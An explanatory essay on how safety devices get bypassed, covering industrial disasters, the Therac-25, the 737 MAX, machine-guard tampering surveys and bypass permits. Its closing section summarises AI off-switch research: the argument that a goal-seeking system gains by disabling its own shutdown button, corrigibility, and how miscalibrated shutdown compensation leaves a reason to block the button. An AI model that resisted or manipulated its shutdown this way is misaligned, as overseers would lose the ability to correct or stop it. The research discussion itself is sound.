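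The crew had also bypassed a protection on the control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well. Air pressure kept gas out of the panel, and if the pressure fell, the protection was supposed to cut the power before gas could reach a spark. Opening the panel's doors could also cut the power, and the crew then had to restart the panel. These needless shutdowns interrupted the controls of the blowout preventer, which was itself a protection. Williams testified that, according to a supervisor, the crew had left the device bypassed for five years and Transocean's other rigs did the same. The *Los Angeles Times* described the device as a valve that shuts off gas, but the Coast Guard's version is probably more reliable because it cites the hearing transcript and explains what the device did. Investigators could not establish whether the panel ignited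 anything.

It was also unclear who had the authority to order a stop. One manager commanded the rig while it was connected to a well, but the captain was supposed to take over in an emergency. After the explosions, the captain asked that manager for permission to disconnect. A subsea supervisor had already pressed the disconnect button. The panel appeared to respond, but the supervisor determined that the signal had never left the panel, so the confusion on the bridge probably did not change the outcome.

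### Gradual acceptance, or design and cost?

The usual explanation for such accidents is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a seal in one of its boosters. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and they accepted more damage over time. Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed NASA's rules and that their actions did not look like misconduct to them.

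This explanation requires a series of occasions on which a protection was missing, nothing happened, and people came to see its absence as normal. The five-year bypass on the Deepwater Horizon and the sticking gauge at Buncefield fit very well. The missing padlock does not, because nobody can gradually accept a danger they don't know about. The explanation also fits poorly at Bhopal, where a single management decision stopped the refrigeration, and for the Chernobyl operators, who improvised in one night. It fits the reactor's designers better, since they had known about the problem with the rods for three years while the reactors kept running without a disaster.

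The rival view is that design and cost decisions matter more than what operators do. One way to test it is to imagine changing one factor at a time. The tank at Buncefield would very probably not have overflowed if the same overworked staff had had a lever that could not disable the switch. The switch would still have been disabled if the staff had been more careful but had known as little about the padlock. At Chernobyl, more careful operators would have prevented the accident that night, but INSAG noted that a failed pump or a broken fuel channel could have caused a nearly identical one. On the Deepwater Horizon, changing either factor might not have saved the people on the drill floor.

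On this evidence, design explains more than operators' conduct does, particularly at Chernobyl and Buncefield. The evidence for cost as a cause is weaker, because it comes mainly from Bhopal and the judge in the Buncefield case gave cost little weight. Vaughan's theory still helps explain why organisations left faults in place when they knew about them. It was never mainly about careless operators, so evidence of bad design does not refute it.

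These four disasters cannot show how dangerous a typical bypass is, because investigators rarely examine plants where nothing went wrong. If Transocean's whole fleet ran its panels in bypass, the other rigs presumably did so for years without exploding. Surveys of everyday tampering are a better guide to how common bypassing is.

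## When software replaced hardware protection, 1985 to today

A bypassed device can be put back into service, but from the 1970s some manufacturers left protective hardware out of new machines because the computer that ran the machine seemed able to do the same job more cheaply. The best-documented result is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They had little information about how the manufacturer developed its software, so that part of their account is mostly inference.

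### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that this treatment needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the machine fired the X-ray current without the target and filter in place, the concentrated electron beam hit the patient.

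The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built two earlier models with a French company. Both were based on machines that worked without a computer, and the Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and separate circuits for monitoring the beam. On the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to software and decided not to keep all the protective hardware. One programmer wrote the software, reusing routines from the earlier models. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

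On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and quickly confirmed the other values. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

The program ran several tasks at once. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, one task began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for changes only at the start. If the operator began and finished a correction within those eight seconds, the correction appeared on the screen and another task moved the turntable, but the beam settings stayed the same. The machine then fired a beam set for X-rays with the turntable in position for electrons. Only a fast typist could trigger the fault, so it became more likely as operators gained experience.

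The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 prescribed, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), against about 200 for a typical treatment. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed a key to proceed, and the beam hit him again as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later.

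AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the error and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be.

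A different mistake caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program added one to a counter hundreds of times and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command on one of those passes, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

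The Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths, but it had injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students arrived, then stopped for months. The students set off the error by editing their entries in unusual ways, and the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The circuits also hid the error, because a blown fuse gave nobody much reason to suspect the program. The reused routines seemed safe after years of service because the hardware had prevented injuries.

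### Why operators pressed "proceed"

The Therac-25 stopped so often that its operators had learned to continue treatment anyway. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Error messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. An AECL technician later testified that number 54 meant a dose either too high or too low. One operator involved in an overdose said that most messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

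The design also made it easy to continue after a fault. After a serious fault the operator had to reset the machine completely, but after a "pause" the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. Malfunction 54 caused only a pause. A machinist has to disable a worn door switch to avoid its needless stops, but AECL gave operators a key for continuing after a stop. In *The Therac-25*, a review of what had changed in thirty years, Leveson (2017) gives the opposite rule, that a safe state should be easy to reach or keep and hard to leave.

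In November 1985, before the Tyler accidents, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of restarts allowed from five to three.

### Protection independent of the software it guards

The Canadian regulator had also asked for a check on the turntable that did not depend on the computer. A consultant for a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, where a patient had received an overdose in July 1985, had already recommended one, but AECL did not install it at the time. Such a check would very probably have prevented the Yakima accident of 1987, when the turntable was in the wrong place. It is less clear that the check would have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position shown on the screen and the beam was wrong.

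After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL still had not installed permanent changes by the time of the Yakima accident. According to an FDA report, AECL's quality manager said the changes would have prevented the accident.

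In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The approved repairs included an independent sensor on the turntable and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. AECL also corrected the known programming errors, but the FDA did not want to rely on those corrections alone. FDA official Ed Miller wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the added protections would prevent catastrophic results.

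The main argument for independent protection is that it can work even when its designer didn't anticipate the programming error. A circuit that measures the beam and cuts it off only has to detect the dangerous result, without identifying the error that caused it. A second computer running the same program would have the same errors. Leveson and Turner therefore recommend treating software as a single component that must never have sole responsibility for safety.

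After the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed an unexplained burn a few months later, the staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of that figure. Leveson distrusts such figures, arguing that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw, since anyone who knew enough to do so could simply fix it. Her argument is convincing for undiscovered programming errors but weaker for valves and switches, whose failures engineers can count.

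### What software can do better

Protection can still include software. A door switch wired directly to a contactor can only stop the machine or let it run. A programmable safety controller can also measure speed, compare sensors that ought to agree and record which fault caused a stop. Even the repaired Therac-25 combined the new hardware circuit with a similar shutdown in software and error messages that operators could understand.

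Software also makes it practical to offer a safer way of working when the normal protection gets in the way, so a machinist who needs a closer look at the cut has an alternative to disabling the door switch. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, allows a special mode in which a machine runs with a guard open or a protective device disabled. Selecting that mode must switch off all other modes except the emergency stop. Dangerous parts may move only while the operator holds down a control, and only under reduced risk, for instance at low speed. Touching a sensor must not set anything in motion. If a machine can't meet all these conditions, it needs another way to protect the operator.

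But more functions bring more opportunities for mistakes, and a complicated program is harder to check. When a consultant inspected the Therac-25's code, the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy were too complex for the inspection to give much confidence in them. AECL fitted both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. It is probably sensible to let software detect subtle problems and manage the operating modes, and to keep a simpler, separate device to prevent the few outcomes that would be catastrophic.

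Leveson found in 2017 that manufacturers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Where they kept the hardware, software often controlled it. She also wrote that nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, so a program can work exactly as specified and still be dangerous, as happened in an airliner crash a year later.

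### The 737 MAX and its cutout switches

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. To compensate, it added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, so it also pushed the nose down when that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle. When the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again.

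Pilots could protect themselves with a pair of cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor and left them to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing expected crews to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure, and did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

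On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered this fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain's written report did not mention the switches. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft. Their captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times, but neither pilot used the switches, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reminded crews of the procedure while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying in the meantime, and safety depended on operators following an instruction, as it had with the tape on the Therac-25's cursor key.

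On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX did use the switches, about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, trimmed nose-down. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel extremely hard to turn. About two and a half minutes later, the pilots apparently restored the electric power to use the motor. MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. American and French investigators complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew had managed the speed. That criticism has some merit, but the crew had to control the speed while a false stall warning shook the control column and the two pilots' instruments disagreed.

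Cutting off the automation stopped it from doing further harm, but also removed the easiest way to undo the harm already done. On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic commands and left the pilots their electric trim, whereas on the MAX either switch disconnected both. The older arrangement would probably have given the Ethiopian crew a better chance. Neither would have helped a crew that did not think to use the switches.

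China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the United States followed on 13 March, after most other countries. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, but operators had to complete specified work on each aircraft before returning it to service. They had to install new software that compares both sensors, shuts MCAS off if they disagree and lets it act only once for each steep-angle event. Pilots can now always overcome its effect with the control column. Operators also had to separate certain wires, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Europe cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

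The order made the restart conditional on repairs that inspectors could check, whereas the reminder after the first crash had changed neither the aircraft nor MCAS.

### The attack discovered in 2017

Protection software can also be attacked deliberately, a threat neither AECL nor Boeing faced. In August 2017, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down although the process was not in danger. Investigators found malware aimed at the controllers of its safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down automatically in an emergency. Security companies disclosed the malware that December and named it Triton or Trisis. It was the first publicly known malware built to attack such controllers. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 the United States unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute, but no court has tried the case.

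The plant had separate safety controllers, as good practice recommends. This separation protects against a broken component or a programming error in the ordinary control system, but it protects much less against an intruder who can reach both systems over connected networks. A spring-loaded relief valve has no network connection, which is a good reason to keep one even where the electronic protection is excellent.

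During the attack, the safety controllers did respond correctly to an internal fault by going to the safe state, which exposed the intrusion. A shutdown two months earlier had apparently been mistaken for an ordinary malfunction. Plants with networked protection therefore have another reason to investigate every unexplained stop, even when the equipment works normally afterwards.

### The European rules on corrupted and self-evolving software

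The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to guard against deliberate interference. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not make the machine dangerous. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption".

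The machine must also be able to show which safety software it has installed and collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. A log of interventions and software versions must cover the five years after each upload, and national authorities can ask to see it. These records help investigators distinguish an authorised bypass from a defeat, though they do not stop an attacker. They would have helped the Therac-25's users, who asked AECL for a printed record of the machine's actions. AECL replied that the computer did not have enough memory.

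The regulation is less clear about how much security it requires. Under its preamble, measures need only be proportionate and limited to protecting the machine's safety, and people will disagree about which attacks are foreseeable. The machine safety company IBF Solutions says a new standard, EN 50742, describes one way to comply.

Further duties apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change after they leave the factory, for example through learning. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and area of movement. It must record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while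 the machine is learning.

Once any machine has received a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping, whether or not the machine learns. The drafters were probably thinking of faults and operating errors, but the wording would also cover an AI agent that tries to prevent its own stop.

These duties will apply from 20 January 2027, when the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the original text gave 14 January because the EU had miscalculated the date, which it corrected within days. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked to delay the cybersecurity duties until December 2027 so that companies would not have to prepare separately for another EU law on the security of digital products. The amendments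 of July 2026 did not grant the delay. EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risks, still gave 20 January in its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published that August.

The European Union's July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how the law treats AI in machines. Manufacturers would otherwise have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's general AI Act. The European Commission must now write the relevant AI Act requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

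Much will also depend on which AI systems count as safety components. According to the preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to improve performance or convenience. This distinction is easy to apply to a camera that stops a robot when someone comes near, but it would be harder to apply to a program like the Therac-25's, which both set the beam and checked whether it was safe to turn on.

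## Why workers defeat safety devices, and what reduces it

Researchers have mostly studied how often people disable safeguards, and why, by asking inspectors and safety professionals. Their answers explain the reasons fairly well, but are much weaker evidence of how common disabling safeguards is and whether it is declining.

### How common defeat is

The best-known estimate is that 37% of safeguards are out of action because of tampering, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. It comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's accident insurers, which averaged the estimates in 940 short questionnaires from people connected with metalworking companies. Inspectors put the total at 38% and companies' own safety specialists at 32%, but individual answers varied far more than that. The insurers described the respondents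 as about 1,000 experts, though roughly a third were other participants in training courses.

Sources disagree about what the 37% refers to. A press release on the website of DGUV, the umbrella body of the accident insurers, applies it to "all stationary industrial machines". But the question in the original questionnaire was about protective devices, and so is the table in Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, an English article by three of the researchers. The difference matters because a machine can have several protective devices. If every machine had three, and people defeated 37% of them at random, three-quarters of machines would have at least one defeated device. Defeats probably cluster on the same machines, which would lower that share, but converting one figure into the other requires knowing how much they cluster.

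DGUV's research institute, IFA, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, this time about machines. Most were safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the results.

| | Study published in 2006 | Survey of 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10.0% |
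| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| Wood and metal companies only | No separate figure | 39.6% |

The 37% and 27% figures count different things in different industries, so they do not show that defeat became less common. The later estimate for wood and metal companies is, if anything, slightly higher than the earlier one. Of the respondents, 57% believed that defeat had become less common over the previous decade, and 19% believed it had become more common. But they were relying on memory, and they had volunteered after seeing the survey at trade fairs, in journals or on social media, so they may not be typical.

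Random inspections would give a better estimate, though still an incomplete one. Apfeld and colleagues considered examining all of the roughly 133,000 companies that the metalworking insurers covered, but decided that it would cost too much. Inspectors would also miss many cases, because workers can often restore a safeguard before a visit. The 2006 study also includes sales evidence that does not depend on estimates. Switch manufacturers admitted in confidence that they sold far more actuators, the parts that belong on the doors, than switches. Some of the extra actuators must have replaced damaged ones, but the imbalance suggests that defeat was widespread.

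The accident figures are even rougher. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that tampering causes about 10,000 occupational injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal. The survey's published results don't include that total, though 26% of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised. In the 2006 study, respondents attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards. A quarter of the machine accidents in the German statistics of the late 1990s would be more than 30,000 a year. Machine accidents may have become rarer since then, but neither number has a firm basis, because the insurers' statistics did not record whether someone had defeated a safeguard.

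### What workers gain

In the second part of the 2006 study, inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard or someone pointed one out. They recorded 202 cases, mostly on machining centres (computer-controlled machines that mill and drill), lathes, milling machines and presses.

Of the tampered machines whose age the inspectors recorded, 58% dated from 1995 or later and were at most about ten years old, so old equipment was not the main problem. This does not show that workers tamper with new machines more often than old ones, because the researchers did not know the ages of all the machines in use. They suspected that European safety rules, binding since 1995, had led manufacturers to enclose machines without considering how people would work on them. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

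In one of the cases, a worker had no permitted way to do a job. A company used a machining centre from 2001 to finish large moulds. Before cutting, the operator had to guide the tool by hand to a starting point deep inside the mould, but could not see that point well enough through the window of the closed door. With the door open, the machine's setting mode allowed at most 50 revolutions per minute, but the cutter needed at least 5,000 to survive contact with the metal. Someone had therefore disabled the door interlock. The standard for such machines already provided for a more suitable mode, but the company had not ordered it, and adding it to this machine would have required a new control system.

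Workers had defeated safeguards for automatic operation on 100 of the machines, and 60 of those had no safe way to do the necessary manual work. Another chapter of the same report gives that share as only 30 to 40%, so the exact figure is doubtful. On the remaining machines, workers mainly complained that the guard slowed them down or blocked their view. The researchers doubted the complaint about the view on machining centres, because coolant and flying metal hide the workpiece even with the door open.

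British research points to similar tasks. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, the summary of a report known as RR974, lists setting up, proving (trying out a new program), removing swarf and deburring (taking off rough edges). Workers commonly defeated the interlocks on "semi-CNC" machines, which combine manual and computer control. Managers and supervisors, as well as operators, regarded this as normal. The study was small, and Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* describes it as qualitative. HSE warns that the findings may not apply to British engineering as a whole, so they are more useful as support for the German findings about tasks than as an estimate of how often workers defeat interlocks.

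RR974 divides the influences on operators into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones. In health promotion, predisposing influences are beliefs and attitudes that incline someone to act, enabling influences make the action possible, and reinforcing influences reward it afterwards. In the German cases, operators thought the danger was small (predisposing), about three-quarters of the defeats required no special tool or purchase (enabling), and the work then went faster and usually nobody objected (reinforcing).

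On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the danger from the defeated safeguard at 2.5 on average, and safety professionals, mostly inspectors, rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to learning from experience, in which "nothing has happened a thousand times" becomes "nothing ever happens". But when inspectors could not question an operator, they filled in the operator's answers themselves, so part of the gap may reflect what inspectors think of operators.

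Workers also tend to leave a safeguard defeated after finishing the task they defeated it for. In 69% of the cases, they did not restore it for automatic production, although they could nearly always have done so quickly. People who don't know about the change may then use the machine.

### Managers' tolerance

Managers have a reason to overlook a defeat that speeds up production. In the 2006 study, 83% of the answers from or on behalf of operators were that the defeat benefited the company. Companies tolerated defeat in about 60% of the cases and expected it of their operators in 14%. In about one case in ten, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the company how to get round the safeguard.

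In the later survey, respondents reported more defeat and more accidents where managers tolerated defeat. The estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards was 33% there and 23% elsewhere, and the share with permanently defeated safeguards was 10.9% and 5.7%. The accident rate was 37% where managers tolerated defeat and 18% elsewhere. This rate is apparently the share of respondents who knew of an accident caused by defeat.

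This correlation does not prove that tolerance causes defeat. The survey measured tolerance by whether a superior had known about a defeat in the company, but a superior can know about a defeat and stop it. Superiors are also more likely to learn of a defeat in a company that has many, so some of the correlation would appear even if managers had no influence. Company size may also explain some of it, since small firms had both more defeated machines and more managers who knew.

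Managers probably still make some difference, since they choose the machines, set the deadlines and decide what happens when someone reports a problem. Stefan Otto, who wrote up the survey, told EUROGIP that until all workplaces have user-friendly safeguards, "superiors are the best protection".

### Scoring the incentive to defeat

German researchers used the finding that workers defeat safeguards for particular tasks to develop a method for predicting where tampering will happen. IFA's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) lists an assessment matrix and an app among the results of the 2006 study.

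The assessor first lists every operating mode of the machine and every task done on it, including setting up, clearing faults and cleaning. For each combination of mode and task, the assessor asks whether the mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it with the safeguard in place. If not, the incentive to defeat the safeguard is high. If the task is possible, the incentive rises with what the worker would gain without the safeguard, so the assessor rates gains such as speed, precision, a better view, less effort or fewer interruptions.

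The table applies this reasoning to a CNC lathe that Apfeld and colleagues describe. The speeds are theirs, and the ratings are illustrative.

| Task | Automatic mode, door closed | Setting mode, door open, at most 50 rpm | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the tool to the workpiece to find its position | Poor view | Needs about 1,000 rpm | High |
| Polishing with emery cloth | Hands cannot reach | Needs more than 1,000 rpm | High |
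| Removing the sharp edge of a hole | Hands cannot reach | Needs more than 500 rpm | High |
| Boring out the jaws of the chuck | Sometimes possible with a program | Needs more than 500 rpm | High |
| Changing the workpiece | Not possible | Possible with the spindle at rest | Low |

An average for the whole machine would hide these differences. The lathe might run safely behind its door for most of the week, yet the operator could still have a strong reason to disable the interlock whenever they set up a new job. The recorded cases fit this pattern: workers defeated safety devices for setting up on 101 machines and for changing a workpiece on only 17.

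But the speed limit is there for safety. Irwin Mitchell's *Engineering firms warned about interlocking guards* describes an accident at the British company TG Engineering in which a CNC machine running without its interlocked guard flung out pieces of metal. The guard would have restricted the machine to 50 rpm. The designer therefore has to find another way to control the danger that still allows enough speed for the work, and then reassess the task.

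Polishing is the hardest task to make safe because the operator holds the emery board with both hands and cannot also hold down an enabling device (a control that lets the machine move only while it is pressed). Apfeld and colleagues thought that restricting the machine's other movements and adding workplace rules could still protect the operator adequately. They also noted that a lathe designed for manual work with some automatic functions would often be the better choice. In that case, the company has bought the wrong machine for the job, and improving the door switch will not solve the problem.

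ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, includes this kind of assessment in the design process. According to Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a manufacturer's guide to an earlier edition, designers start with the basic requirements for choosing and installing the interlock. They then consider whether people still have a motive to defeat it and try to remove that motive, for instance by adding an operating mode. If a motive remains, they make the interlock harder to defeat. An annex to the standard contains an assessment table similar to the German one.

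The method can find an incentive only in a task that somebody has listed. A manufacturer may not know that a customer polishes parts by hand, and in about half of the 2006 cases the company had not considered its operators and maintenance staff when buying machines. Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, therefore advises companies to involve these workers in writing the specification. The score also measures only the temptation to defeat a device, so it cannot predict how many workers will do so. But an employer can use it before anyone has tampered with a device. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* says that a machine with a high incentive for tampering is unsafe and that companies must not operate it.

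### Comparing the remedies

Neither German study measured defeat before and after introducing a remedy. The 2020 to 2022 survey asked safety professionals what they thought worked, and they most often chose "intelligent safeguards" (72%), such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery, and a clear commitment by management (67%). The case for each remedy therefore rests mainly on how well it addresses the reasons workers defeat safety devices.

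Better design has the strongest case because it can remove the motive for defeating a device. *Machine safety* (2012), an article for KAN, the German commission on safety standards, puts reducing the incentive first, then making defeat harder, then detecting it. Improvements can be simple. According to *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, RR974 suggests video cameras inside the machine and damage-resistant windows that operators can still see through after years of flying metal. But a camera can get dirty, and its flat picture makes distances hard to judge. Replacing a door with sensors also removes the barrier that stops flying metal.

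Special modes help if the operator has to work with the door open. Meissner, a German manufacturer of foundry tools, told the researchers that defeating the safeguards saved a great deal of time when setting up its milling machines. On machines with suitable modes, workers could save that time without defeating the safeguards. But one of those modes, for watching the process, suspends most of the safeguards and does not require an enabling device. Apfeld and colleagues found that companies often misused it, and warned that it can quickly become the only mode anyone uses. The law allows this mode only where there is no alternative, but even then it protects the operator hardly better than a machine whose safeguards have been defeated, so someone has to check when people use it.

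Making interlocks harder to defeat is worthwhile because most recorded defeats were easy, taking about twelve minutes on average. The extra effort should discourage workers who would gain only a little convenience. It will do less where a job is impossible with the safeguard working. Apfeld and colleagues expected workers in that position to find another method, and Meissner's safety officer thought a determined employee could defeat any safeguard. The machine's controller can also check whether the door signals make sense and stop the machine if they don't. That makes a defeat harder to hide, but an overly sensitive check will cause needless stops and give workers a new reason to tamper.

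Supervision works faster than redesign, and it is the main option for a company that can't replace its machines soon. Supervisors can find disabled safety devices on regular rounds and ask operators what they were trying to do. This works only if supervisors have the time or money to fix the problem. If a supervisor restores an interlock but keeps the same deadline for a job that the machine can't do safely, operators will probably disable the interlock again.

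Penalties are harder to judge. Nearly half the respondents in the later survey wanted management to respond more firmly to defeat, but Otto sees little benefit in assigning blame when investigating the causes, because people defeat a safeguard only if it obstructs their work. Both views can be right. Punishing an operator for a defeat that the company expected is unfair and encourages others to hide what they do. A penalty makes more sense where the worker has been trained to use a safe, practical method. Meissner first explained the rule and confiscated the means of defeat, and threatened consequences under employment law only if the worker did it again. Fines on companies, like those in the British lathe cases, put pressure on the people who can change the machine or the schedule.

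### Permits that make a bypass visible and make it expire

Process plants commonly require a permit to bypass a safety device. The permit states which device will be bypassed, why, who approved it and what protection will replace it. It also sets a deadline for restoring and testing the device. A list or display in the control room shows all current bypasses so that the next shift knows about them.

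The expiry time deals with forgotten bypasses. Suppose a repair takes four hours, but nobody restores the protection for four weeks. The plant then runs without it for 672 hours, 668 of them after the repair is finished. Halving the repair time would barely reduce the total, but a permit that expires at the end of an eight-hour shift would remove nearly all of it. At La Porte, where an interlock stayed bypassed from spring to November, an expiring permit would have forced someone to look for the air line or explain why it was still there.

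When a bypass expires, the system should normally alert a responsible person rather than switch the protection back on automatically. A device that comes back on during a repair could shut down the plant or move a valve while someone is working on it. If the job needs more time, the person who approved the bypass can extend it after checking that the substitute measures still work.

Permits have a narrower role on factory machines. Under Otto's checklist, disabling a safeguard is not allowed "even in exceptional cases", and companies should instead use special operating modes with their own protective measures. In the later survey, however, 12% of respondents considered defeat tolerable in exceptional circumstances. Some respondents also wanted guidance from their insurers on which exceptions the rules permit and what should replace the safeguard. For a daily task, an operating mode is usually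 better than a permit, because the machine itself enforces the lower speed or the use of an enabling device, while a permit depends on people following it.

A permit system can also become a formality. On the Deepwater Horizon, where a protective device reportedly stayed bypassed for five years, a manager could have signed a new permit every week without making anyone safer. Companies can guard against this by requiring a more senior person to approve each extension and by counting how often they bypass the same device. Repeated extensions are a sign that the device is faulty or unsuited to the work, and that the company should repair or redesign it.

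## The off-switch problem in AI research, 2015 to 2026

Workers usually defeat a safeguard because it gets in the way of a job they have to finish. Since 2015, researchers have studied whether an AI system could have the same kind of reason to interfere with its own off switch.

### Why a goal can conflict with the switch

The argument does not assume a survival instinct. Suppose a robot chooses whichever plan it predicts is most likely to bring its owner coffee. If someone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee never arrives, so a plan that disables the switch scores higher than one that leaves it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to reach. When researchers write that such a system "wants" or "prefers"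 something, they mean that it acts as if it did.

The argument is weaker for a system with several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on can serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Whether the robot leaves the switch alone then depends on the weight of each goal, which the coffee example doesn't settle.

### Indifference to shutdown

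In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong described the kind of system they wanted in *Corrigibility*. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

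One early proposal, which Armstrong developed and the 2015 paper examined, compensates the system for a shutdown. If the system expects to score 10 by continuing and 0 after a shutdown, the designers add 10 to the shutdown score, so the system gains nothing by blocking the button. But the compensation has to match the loss exactly at every moment. If it stays at 10 while the value of continuing rises to 12, the system gains 2 by blocking the button. If the value of continuing falls to 8, the system gains 2 by pressing the button.

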